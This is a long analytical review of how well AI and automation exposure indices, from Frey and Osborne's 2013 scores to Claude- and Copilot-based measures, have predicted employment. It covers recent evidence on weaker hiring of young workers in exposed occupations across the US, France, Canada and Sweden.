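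According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined three indices of theoretical exposure with two based on use of Claude and Copilot in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026). The agency converted the indices into percentile ranks, which avoids their disagreements about levels of exposure, and sorted occupations into four categories from low to very high. The categories are relative, so some occupations would be rated "very high" even if AI could do almost nothing. The top category has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. The agency expects employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5%.

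## Exposure indices made before 2022 and the employment that followed

Researchers can now check the exposure indices published before ChatGPT against several years of employment data. The tests so far mostly support the indices' ranking of occupations, though weakly. They do not support the job losses that many readers inferred from Frey and Osborne's 47%. Wherever researchers tested a simpler benchmark alongside an index, the benchmark did at least as well.

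### High-risk occupations grew more slowly

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) is the broadest test, covering 38 broad occupations in 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2012 to 2019. It used risk scores that Nedelkoska and Quintini had derived from a 2012 survey of workers. Employment grew by an average of 6% (about 0.8% a year) in the half of the occupations with the higher scores and 18% (about 2.4% a year) in the other half.

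According to the OECD's 2021 policy brief on the study, the scores were good predictors of employment growth. They were right on average but wrong about some prominent occupations. Food preparation assistants ranked first for risk, with half their jobs at high risk, but their numbers grew faster than those of any other occupation except information technology professionals. The number of assemblers, who ranked third, also grew faster than average. Of the six occupations that shrank, five were in the riskier half, and the sixth, sales workers, ranked 20th of 38.

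These averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size. By this measure, employment in Finland fell by 2%, although total employment there rose by 3.3%. Total employment rose in all 21 countries, by 8.4% on average.

Across the 21 countries, employment did not grow more slowly where the scores put more jobs at high risk, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in wealth, taxes and labour-market rules. In 2012 the share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, but employment then grew faster than average in Slovakia and slower than average in Norway. The OECD suggests that automation may have raised productivity and therefore demand, since the higher-risk countries also had somewhat faster productivity growth. Forecasters have nevertheless used Frey and Osborne's scores to produce national totals for Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Africa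 and many other countries.

Slower growth in an occupation did not always hurt the people who usually did the work. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The employment rate of people with little education still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by about four percentage points as fewer people left school early.

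Two tests of Frey and Osborne's scores on American data found a weaker pattern. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, matched the scores to BLS employment figures for 701 occupations. From 2013 to 2018, occupations above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk grew by about 7.4% and the rest by 10.9%, or 1.4% and 2.1% a year. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The result was clearer when they used the full range of scores instead of the cut-off. An occupation with a score of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a score of 0, but the scores accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

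ITIF's *Oops* extends the comparison to the end of 2021 and reports a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and worse job growth, so risk accounts for about 7% of the variation. Its two examples are exceptions to this pattern. Insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, at the bottom, shrank by 8.9%. The official projections accounted for much more of the variation in Atalay's test (about 26%), but that test used shares of employment instead of growth.

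The most recent test, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), sorted 70 American occupations by Frey and Osborne's scores and tracked their employment from 2019 to 2024. On average, employment fell by 3% in the 36 high-risk occupations and 6% in the 18 with moderate scores, and rose by 8% in the 16 with low scores. The high-risk group declined less than the moderate group because of one occupation, models, which grew by 131% despite a score of 0.98. Without models, the high-risk average is also about −6%. The 70 occupations are unrepresentative because Broady and colleagues started from those that a later AI index had rated highest and lowest. The pandemic also disrupted many of them.

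Georgieff and Hyee (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and employment*, adapted an early version of Felten's index of AI-related abilities to 23 countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth from 2012 to 2019. Among occupations where workers used computers a lot, the more exposed ones grew faster. Where workers used computers little, there were signs that average working hours grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations.

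Georgieff and Hyee suggest that people with good digital skills can use AI to become more productive and move to more valuable tasks. But few firms used AI before 2019, so there was little effect to detect. The positive link between exposure and employment may only reflect the rapid growth of computing jobs, which would have happened anyway. The link is therefore weak evidence about both AI and the index.

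| Test | Scores | Occupations and period | Growth at high and low scores | Simpler benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieff and Milanez | OECD risk of automation | 38 in 21 countries, 2012–19 | 6% and 18% | none |
| Coelli and Borland | Frey and Osborne | 701 in the US, 2013–18 | 7% and 11% | routine work; did better |
| ITIF | Frey and Osborne | over 600 in the US, 2013–21 | correlation of 0.26 | none |
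| Broady and colleagues | Frey and Osborne | 70 in the US, 2019–24 | −3% and +8% | none |
| Georgieff and Hyee | Felten, adapted | 23 countries, 2012–19 | no clear link | none |

### A simpler index did as well

Frey and Osborne argued that focusing on routine work was no longer an adequate way to think about computers and jobs. Coelli and Borland tested this by sorting the same occupations into four groups, according to whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% in five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%.

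These four groups accounted for 8.2% of the variation in growth between occupations, and adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised the figure to 8.4%. Routine task intensity accounted for 5.3%, or 5.4% with the scores added. In both cases the scores' own link with growth became too small to distinguish from zero. The routine index was at a disadvantage because it uses old job descriptions and could not score 35 occupations that had appeared since 1970, mostly in computing and medicine.

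The two approaches overlap because Frey and Osborne classed 81% of routine mental jobs as high risk, but only 12% of non-routine mental ones. They differ most on manual work. Frey and Osborne classed 61% of routine manual jobs and 49% of non-routine manual jobs as high risk, yet employment in both groups grew about as fast as it did among managers and professionals. The number of personal care aides, whom they also classed as high risk, rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

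Coelli and Borland trace the error to the 70 occupations that the Oxford group labelled by hand. Frey and Osborne named dexterity and awkward workspaces as obstacles to automation, but they gave higher automation scores to occupations that involve more of them. The group had labelled sheet metal workers, sewing machine operators, dishwashers and taxi drivers as automatable. Employment fitted the theory about obstacles better than it fitted the labels, since growth was 6.3 points slower in the third of jobs that needed the least dexterity and similar skills than in the middle third.

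Some of the labels for office work look doubtful too. The group marked accountants and auditors as automatable, although the tasks listed for those jobs include interviewing workers and advising managers. The question the group answered assumed that machines would have all the data they needed, so it left out the work of gathering information.

Routine task intensity, the simpler index, did as well as Frey and Osborne's scores, but neither predicted employment very well. When Coelli and Borland started from 2010 instead of 2013, routine task intensity accounted for 2.5% of the variation in employment change across occupations and Frey and Osborne's scores for 1.0%, and neither link was statistically significant at the 5% level. The four occupational groups still accounted for 6.2%. In the 2010s, knowing that a job was routine office or sales work was a better guide to which occupations would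 shrink than the finer scores were.

Atalay's finding that Frey and Osborne's scores added information to the official projections does not contradict this, because an index of routine work might have added as much.

An even simpler benchmark is each occupation's own past growth, which neither Coelli and Borland nor the OECD brief uses. It could matter a good deal, because Liu et al. (2025) found that, over a long period, new technology consistently raised demand for occupations with higher pay and educational requirements. If that is right, almost any index that scored less-educated workers' jobs as risky would have looked accurate in the 2010s, even if it contained no insight into robots or machine learning.

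### Did the high-risk jobs become more automated?

An occupation can grow slowly for reasons unrelated to automation, so some researchers have tested whether the scores predicted automation itself rather than employment. O*NET surveys workers, who rate how automated their job is from 1 to 5. In *Predicting Job Automation*, Sampson compared the ratings for 397 jobs in the 2011 and 2023 versions of O*NET.

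Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the 2023 ratings of how automated jobs were, and Sampson's model, based on how much creativity and personal contact a job needs, accounted for 11.5%. The 2011 ratings alone accounted for 45.9%. Forecasters want to know how much automation will change, but the two models accounted for almost none of the variation in the change from 2011 to 2023 (0.0% and 0.1%).

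Frey and Osborne's scores slightly predicted later ratings once Sampson controlled for the 2011 rating. Of two jobs with the same 2011 rating, one with a score of 1 was later rated about 0.19 points higher on the five-point scale than one with a score of 0.

Sampson was surprised to find that the least automated jobs in 2011 tended to become more automated, and the most automated ones less so. Two suggested explanations are that firms had already done the easy automation and that AI was moving into skilled work. Chance variation in the ratings would also account for at least part of the pattern. Each rating averages the answers of about 30 people, so some jobs got a high figure in 2011 partly by chance, and their ratings would drift back towards the average in the next survey even if the work had not changed.

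The average rating also fell slightly, by 0.12 points, and workers in 61% of the jobs reported less automation than before. American work is unlikely to have become less automated between 2011 and 2023, and Sampson offers two reasons why workers might report that it did. People who once thought of a word processor as automation may now take it for granted. The most automated work also drops out of the survey because no workers are left to answer questions about it, as when a website takes over travel booking.

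*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 reports of automation levels in 832 types of American job from 1999 to 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in automation. A set of 25 ordinary O*NET job features accounted for about 55%, and the strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. The features that mattered did not change over the 20 years, so Scholl and Hanson saw no sign of a new kind of automation. Increases in automation predicted changes in neither pay nor employment. According to a May 2025 note on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, five more years of data made little difference.

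Scholl and Hanson conclude that workers would have little to fear from an automation revolution, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Hanson concedes on his blog that changes in how people use the word "automated" may hide a rise in automation, and that there may be effects in narrow categories such as jobs that use robots. An average effect of zero could also hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. The study is better evidence against the claim, common when it was published, that the 2010s had already brought a break with the past.

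### Webb's back-test on robots and software

Webb's patent index is unusual because it was tested on earlier technologies before being used for AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) scored occupations by their overlap with patents for industrial robots, and then with patents for software. The occupations with the highest scores lost employment and pay as those technologies spread. Webb then applied the relationship between score and loss in those two cases to scores built from AI patents.

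The back-test supports the first half of the method by showing that patent text can identify, at least in hindsight, the jobs a technology affects. To test whether this would have worked as a forecast, a researcher would have to use only patents that existed before the job losses began.

The second half, which turns a score into a number of jobs, is much less secure. The losses that followed robots and software also depended on adoption, costs and customer demand, which patents do not record. Applying the old relationship to AI assumes that these factors will be about the same. Two technologies are also a small sample, and economists already regarded both as ways of replacing workers. A third technology that mostly helped workers do more, and so increased demand for them, might have produced a relationship with the opposite sign.

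The AI patents also predate ChatGPT. A method that correctly identified welders' jobs as exposed using robot patents can still miss copywriters' jobs if the AI patents concern fraud detection and medical diagnosis.

### What is left to test in the 47%

Frey and Osborne can answer most of their critics by citing their own paper. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They also said they were not forecasting how the mix of occupations would change. They estimated the technical potential for automation, which firms can leave unused for decades, as they did with the robots of the 1980s.

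But the paper is not consistent about this. Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", and wrote that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon". That is a claim about which jobs go first, so it is fair to test it against employment. Coelli and Borland accept the disclaimer and ask only whether the scores help to explain which occupations grew more slowly than others. In the tests above, the scores help a little, but no more than a measure of routine work does.

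The popular reading of Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of lost jobs has so far been wrong by a wide margin. If the high-risk occupations had been disappearing at a steady pace over 20 years, they would have lost a quarter of their jobs between 2013 and 2018, but their employment grew by 7.4%. ITIF also treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost to technology, and points out that the US had added 16 million jobs since 2013. These figures count against the newspapers' reading more than against Frey and Osborne's own work.

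The 47% can be tested only as a claim about what machines can do. Testing it would mean checking, for each occupation on the list, whether equipment now exists that can do all of the work, regardless of its price or whether anyone has bought it. The check would best start with the 37 occupations that the Oxford group labelled automatable, because every other score derives from the labels. The group judged occupations against the best equipment available, so the labels are claims about 2013 or soon after. On that reading, the label for taxi drivers was at least a decade early. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2023 that firms had so far used self-driving vehicles mainly in places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, though robotaxi trials were under way in several cities. The check would also need a deadline, and "a decade or two" from 2013 ends by 2033.

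### Frey and Osborne's second look

In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought that people would keep doing work that requires creativity or social skill unless there was a major leap in technology, and they put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk. Generative AI led them to ask, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do.

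They now thought that AI could potentially do many social tasks that did not require people to be in the room, so tasks that people can do remotely might be automated. They also accepted that it could do creative work that recombines existing ideas, such as film sequels. They still regarded personal relationships, truly new ideas and manual work in unpredictable places as hard to automate.

They did not expect generative AI to cause widespread job losses at first. They compared it with satellite navigation, which let people without detailed knowledge of a city drive for Uber. When Uber entered a city, jobs did not disappear, but drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10%. They expected language models to let average writers and designers undercut better ones in the same way. An exposure index would score these occupations highly, but a researcher who counted only jobs would miss the effect on pay.

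Frey and Osborne also became more specific about which jobs would disappear. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish, and thought that firms would probably automate the work of copy editors and forklift drivers. The figures that Broady and colleagues compiled for 2019–24 mostly cover the years before this forecast, so they show only whether the forecast followed an existing trend. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, 33% among proofreaders and copy markers, and 7% among customer service representatives. It rose by 28% among operators of industrial trucks and tractors, the category that includes forklift drivers.

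They also predicted that making existing models bigger would not greatly widen the scope of automation, and that the obstacles they had listed in 2013 would last for the foreseeable future. But by early 2026, according to Broady and colleagues, Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write code, only to review what AI had written. Language models had also scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence on which people averaged 56%. Twice in ten years, these two leading specialists misjudged how soon machines could do certain kinds of work, including software engineering both times.

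### How the ranking changed between 2013 and the 2020s

Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores with the "AI applicability" scores of Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), which are based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. An occupation's AI applicability score is higher when people use Copilot for a larger share of its activities and when Copilot helps more successfully. The two measures rate much of the workforce differently. The average AI applicability score was 0.17 for the occupations that Frey and Osborne had called high risk, 0.21 for the moderate group and 0.29 for the low-risk group, which reverses the 2013 order.

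| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Reporters and journalists | 0.07 | 0.39 | −6% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |

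Telemarketers and proofreaders are near the top of both Frey and Osborne's list and the newer AI list, because machines that follow rules and machines that write can both do much of their work. Writers moved from low exposure to high exposure, and roofers moved from high to low. Of the 16 occupations that Frey and Osborne scored below 0.3, 12 now have high AI scores.

Those 12 occupations grew by only about 2% on average between 2019 and 2024. The low-risk group as a whole grew by 8%, because the other four (ship engineers, oral surgeons, prosthodontists and supervisors of firefighters) averaged about 27%. This fits the idea that the 2013 list was already becoming a less reliable guide to safe jobs, but the evidence is weak because some of these occupations are tiny and the pandemic affected them differently.

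Part of the change in exposure rankings between 2013 and 2025 comes from the method rather than the technology. Felten's index, which scores abilities instead of whole jobs, put highly educated office workers near the top before ChatGPT existed. Two researchers using the same information about machines in 2019 could have produced rankings that differed as much.

The new order also weakens the case for trusting an index on the grounds that earlier ones did well. The older indices did best at predicting the decline of clerical and low-paid work, which had long been declining already. Liu et al. fit a model to the historical data to explore what AI might do in the medium run. It predicts a reversal, not yet observed, in which demand shifts towards occupations that are less educated, lower paid and more male. If that is right, the older indices' record in the 2010s does not support the new rankings,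 and forecasts based on past trends could fail at the same time as the old indices.

An exposure ranking therefore needs a date. The 2013 scores described what a group of experts thought machines could do at the time, and someone who used them to advise a student in 2023 would have recommended journalism over roofing. Averaging old and new scores does not solve the problem, because it puts both writers and roofers in the middle of the list, although each is near the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other.

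## AI exposure indices and employment since 2022

Researchers have had about three and a half years to test the newer indices, which score occupations by how much of their work language models can do. Employment of workers in their early twenties has been weaker in high-scoring occupations, while older workers in those occupations have done about as well as anyone else. Economists disagree about how much of the gap among young workers AI caused. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey than in the payroll records that first drew attention to it.

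### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by their GPT-4 exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, giving half credit for tasks that need added software.

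From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose by about 10% in the three fifths of jobs least exposed to AI and fell by about 11% in the two fifths most exposed. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (1 − 89/110). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

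Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49. For all ages combined, employment rose by about 6% in the full sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The researchers titled their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

By the same measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% 11 months later. Earlier versions of the study led with a 13% relative decline, which the researchers estimated after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Comparing that 13% with the 19% from 2026 overstates how fast the gap is growing.

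Reduced hiring accounts for the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Departures don't explain it, because young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Changes in base pay have differed little by exposure. In 2023, Frey and Osborne had instead expected AI to push down pay before it eliminated many jobs. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid, exposed occupations.

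How people use AI seems to matter more for employment than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression with three measures from Anthropic's Claude logs: how often users hand tasks over to Claude, how often they use it as an aid, and how much they use it in total. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. Neither of the other two measures had a statistically significant link with employment in this age group.

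The result based on Anthropic's usage data is weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks, because Anthropic published the data in March 2025, more than two years into the period. The result based on the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in early 2023 comes much closer to a true forecast.

### Unemployment by exposure

Household surveys have mostly produced less alarming results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) sorted workers into fifths by Felten's index in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment rose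 gradually whether or not their occupations were exposed.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the tests with four other indices, including Webb's patent score and two sets of Eloundou's ratings. The results were broadly similar, but with the two of the five indices that used language models as raters, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else between 2022–23 and 2024–25. The difference was about 0.2 points with Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings and 0.3 points with a score that another team had built with GPT-3.5. A researcher who had started with either of these indices would have reported a different main finding.

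Another weakness of most exposure scores is that they stay fixed while the models improve. To address this, Dominski and Lee (2025), at the University of Notre Dame, had newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude, rate tasks in a way that let an occupation's exposure rise as AI advanced. They then compared exposure with changes in employment and working hours between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main result conflicts with this, although the two studies cover similar months. The choice of score probably explains much of the disagreement, since both of Eckhardt and Goldschlag's unfavourable results also came from scores that language models had produced.

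In a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Frank and colleagues compared AI exposure scores with state unemployment insurance records by occupation for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of scores did. The data end before ChatGPT, so the result concerns earlier kinds of AI. A combination can also fit past data more easily than a single score can, so it would need a test on later years before anyone relied on it.

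Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to people looking for a first job. Official surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate who has never had a job is not in any exposure group. A graduate who gives up and returns to university does not count as unemployed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag could therefore find little effect while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large one, without either team making a mistake.

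In a study for Anthropic, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. TechInformed reports that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that was only barely statistically significant. Some of the people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or taken different ones.

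### Agreement with official projections

Anthropic's researchers also compared their scores with the BLS employment projections for 2024–34. Each extra 10 points of observed exposure, which counts what people already use Claude for, went with about 0.6 percentage points less projected growth over the decade. Eloundou's scores, which ignore actual use, had no such link with the projections.

This suggests that observed exposure measures something real, but it does not show that it predicts employment, because the projections are themselves forecasts. In the four evaluations described earlier, the projections beat an assumption of equal growth by only 4% to 13%.

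A little algebra shows how little the agreement proves. If an index has a correlation of r with the projections, and the projections have a correlation of s with the outcome, the correlation between the index and the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Atalay's R² of 25.6% for the projections implies that their correlation with the outcome is about 0.5. If the index's correlation with the projections were 0.2, its correlation with the outcome could be anything from −0.75 to 0.95.

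The two forecasts may also share mistakes. Much of the evidence BLS analysts use to adjust their projections for AI is about occupations, such as programming and customer service, where people already use chatbots heavily. An index based on chatbot use would tend to match those adjustments even if both were wrong. The projections also tend to lag behind new technology, so an index that correctly showed AI's effects earlier would differ from them. A better test is to compare the forecasts with employment in each occupation as the annual counts are published.

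### Hiring in France, Canada and Sweden

If AI is holding back young workers, the pattern should also appear outside the United States, and the closest match is in France. In an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. The researchers had a language model rate the tasks in the French employment service's list of occupations and tracked hires and departures of 21- to 29-year-olds from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

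By March 2026, permanent hires in the most exposed occupations were 28% below their level in November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The researchers estimated the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. Departures from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

Fewer departures offset most of the fall in hiring. In a hypothetical occupation with 100 hires and 100 departures a year, a 28% fall in hires and a 23% fall in departures would leave 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of five workers a year. The 28% fall in hiring is not directly comparable with the American 19%, which is a difference in the number of people employed. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms.

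Fewer departures could also have caused the fall in hiring. If nervous employees stay in their jobs, firms have fewer posts to refill, so hiring falls even without AI. This would not explain why hiring and departures both fell most in exposed occupations.

Canadian studies offer less support for a link between AI exposure and job losses. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), of Statistics Canada, found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. They say that some of their results continue trends from before generative AI, and that the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the US could explain others. Job counts can also mislead when a population is growing quickly, because employment can rise while young people's chances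 of finding work fall.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada looked directly at hiring. MoneySense reported the result under the headline "Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring". According to Head Topics (November 2026), youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause common to the whole labour market.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations compared with others. Unemployed people were finding it harder to get jobs in those occupations, while rates of losing or leaving a job stayed about equal. But the bank measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

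Swedish researchers at Örebro University and the research institute Ratio found that young people were getting fewer jobs in AI-related fields while older workers were getting more. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

| Study | Who and where | Outcome | Result in exposed occupations |
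|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, aged 22–25 | employment | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | US, all workers | unemployment | rose less than in the least exposed fifth |
| Dominski and Lee | US, all workers | employment and hours | lower |
| Anthropic | US, young workers | rate of starting jobs | down 14%, barely significant |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France, aged 21–29 | permanent hires | down 28%, against 7.5% |
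| Mehdi and Frenette | Canada | employment | generally grew, as elsewhere |
| Bank of Canada | Canada | job-finding | harder since 2019 |

### Testing the rival explanations

Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and their workers are better paid and more likely to have degrees or to be able to work from home. Anything else that has hurt such jobs since 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

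To check trends before 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced employment of 22- to 25-year-olds back to 2018 for a smaller set of firms. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, since office jobs survived the pandemic better. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, bringing the gap back near its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

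The researchers argue that a correction of earlier over-hiring should have stopped once employment returned to its old level, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the only cause. However, in their figures the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. It averaged about 0.45 points a month in the 29 months from mid-2020 (13 points in total) and about 0.40 points a month in the 43 months after November 2022 (17 points). AI may have started to drive the decline just as the post-pandemic correction ended, but an older cause may also have continued. Frank and colleagues reported in 2026 that conditions in AI-exposed jobs had started to worsen before ChatGPT.

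The researchers also added controls for the rival causes one at a time. The table gives the estimated change in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
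| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates could also explain the changes in employment, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Controlling for how sensitive jobs are to interest rates makes almost no difference to the results, partly because the most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity scores are based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which fell mainly on industries that make goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected software firms and consultancies.

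Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is premature to blame generative AI for the decline in junior hiring, because exposure to AI is strongly correlated with working from home. New recruits may be harder to train and supervise remotely, so firms that went remote would have had a reason to prefer experienced staff. When they accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and hiring became much weaker.

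Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and defined "junior" by role rather than by age. Until someone applies both definitions to the same records, remote work remains a serious rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring.

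Controlling for education cuts the estimate by half or more. If graduates are struggling because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If they are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, it removes a bias. The researchers therefore treat −18 and −9 as two ends of a range. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

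A general freeze in hiring could also produce a gap. American firms have lately been hiring and dismissing few people, which hurts people looking for a first job. Because exposed occupations more often require a degree, more of their recruits start at 22 or later, and a freeze would show up most in that age group. But the researchers found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the sample was small and volatile.

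Comparisons within firms help separate the effect of AI exposure from shocks that hit a whole firm. If a software company loses a big customer and cuts young programmers and young receptionists alike by 20%, while a builder with few exposed jobs expands, exposed jobs seem to be doing badly across the two firms even though there is no gap inside either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed jobs in the same firm and month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds still fell in the two most exposed fifths of jobs. However, the precision of the estimates varied with the size of firm included, and the results shifted when the team improved its data processing, so the gap is better established across firms than within them.

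Another approach is to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. AI World describes a study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum that covers 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior hiring at those firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may have been planning smaller teams anyway. The slowdown also began only weeks after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for it to have replaced anyone.

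Swapping in other indices is the easiest check and one of the weakest. With five alternative measures of exposure, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%. But Rai found that some popular indices mostly pick out office work, so they are not independent checks on one another. Comparing young workers with older ones is a better check. Higher interest rates or a move to remote work should affect an occupation's 40-year-olds as well as its 24-year-olds, but employment of the 40-year-olds kept growing. This does not rule out causes that mainly affect new recruits.

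### Payroll records against national surveys

The gap in the ADP records may not hold for the whole country. Compared with the national economy, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it misses jobs at new companies. If young programmers are moving from established firms to start-ups, the sample would show a fall in their employment without counting their new jobs.

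The usual alternative, the monthly household survey, includes too few young people in each occupation for a clear result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the much larger American Community Survey, which had data through 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 points, with a margin of error from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points.

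Some of the difference between the survey's gap and ADP's may come from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau changed its estimate of immigration in 2024, which altered the weights it gives respondents, and it advises against comparing totals from before and after the change. Without weights, the survey's gap rises to 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's.

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did 7 points worse than the least exposed in ADP but 25 points better in the survey. The payroll figure therefore looks sound for young workers in banks, consultancies and software firms, but not for the whole labour market.

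### Direction, groups and size

The best-supported claim about direction is that exposure is linked to weaker hiring of young people. Research in the US, France and Sweden has found this link, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar findings from the UK. Canada is the main exception. Exposure has so far made little visible difference to total employment. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine the overall effect because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI.

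Among young Americans, job losses are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 21% in the West, the largest regional decline, and by about 7% in the South. Employment in those occupations also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI reducing employment, although those states may also have more of the technology firms that over-hired.

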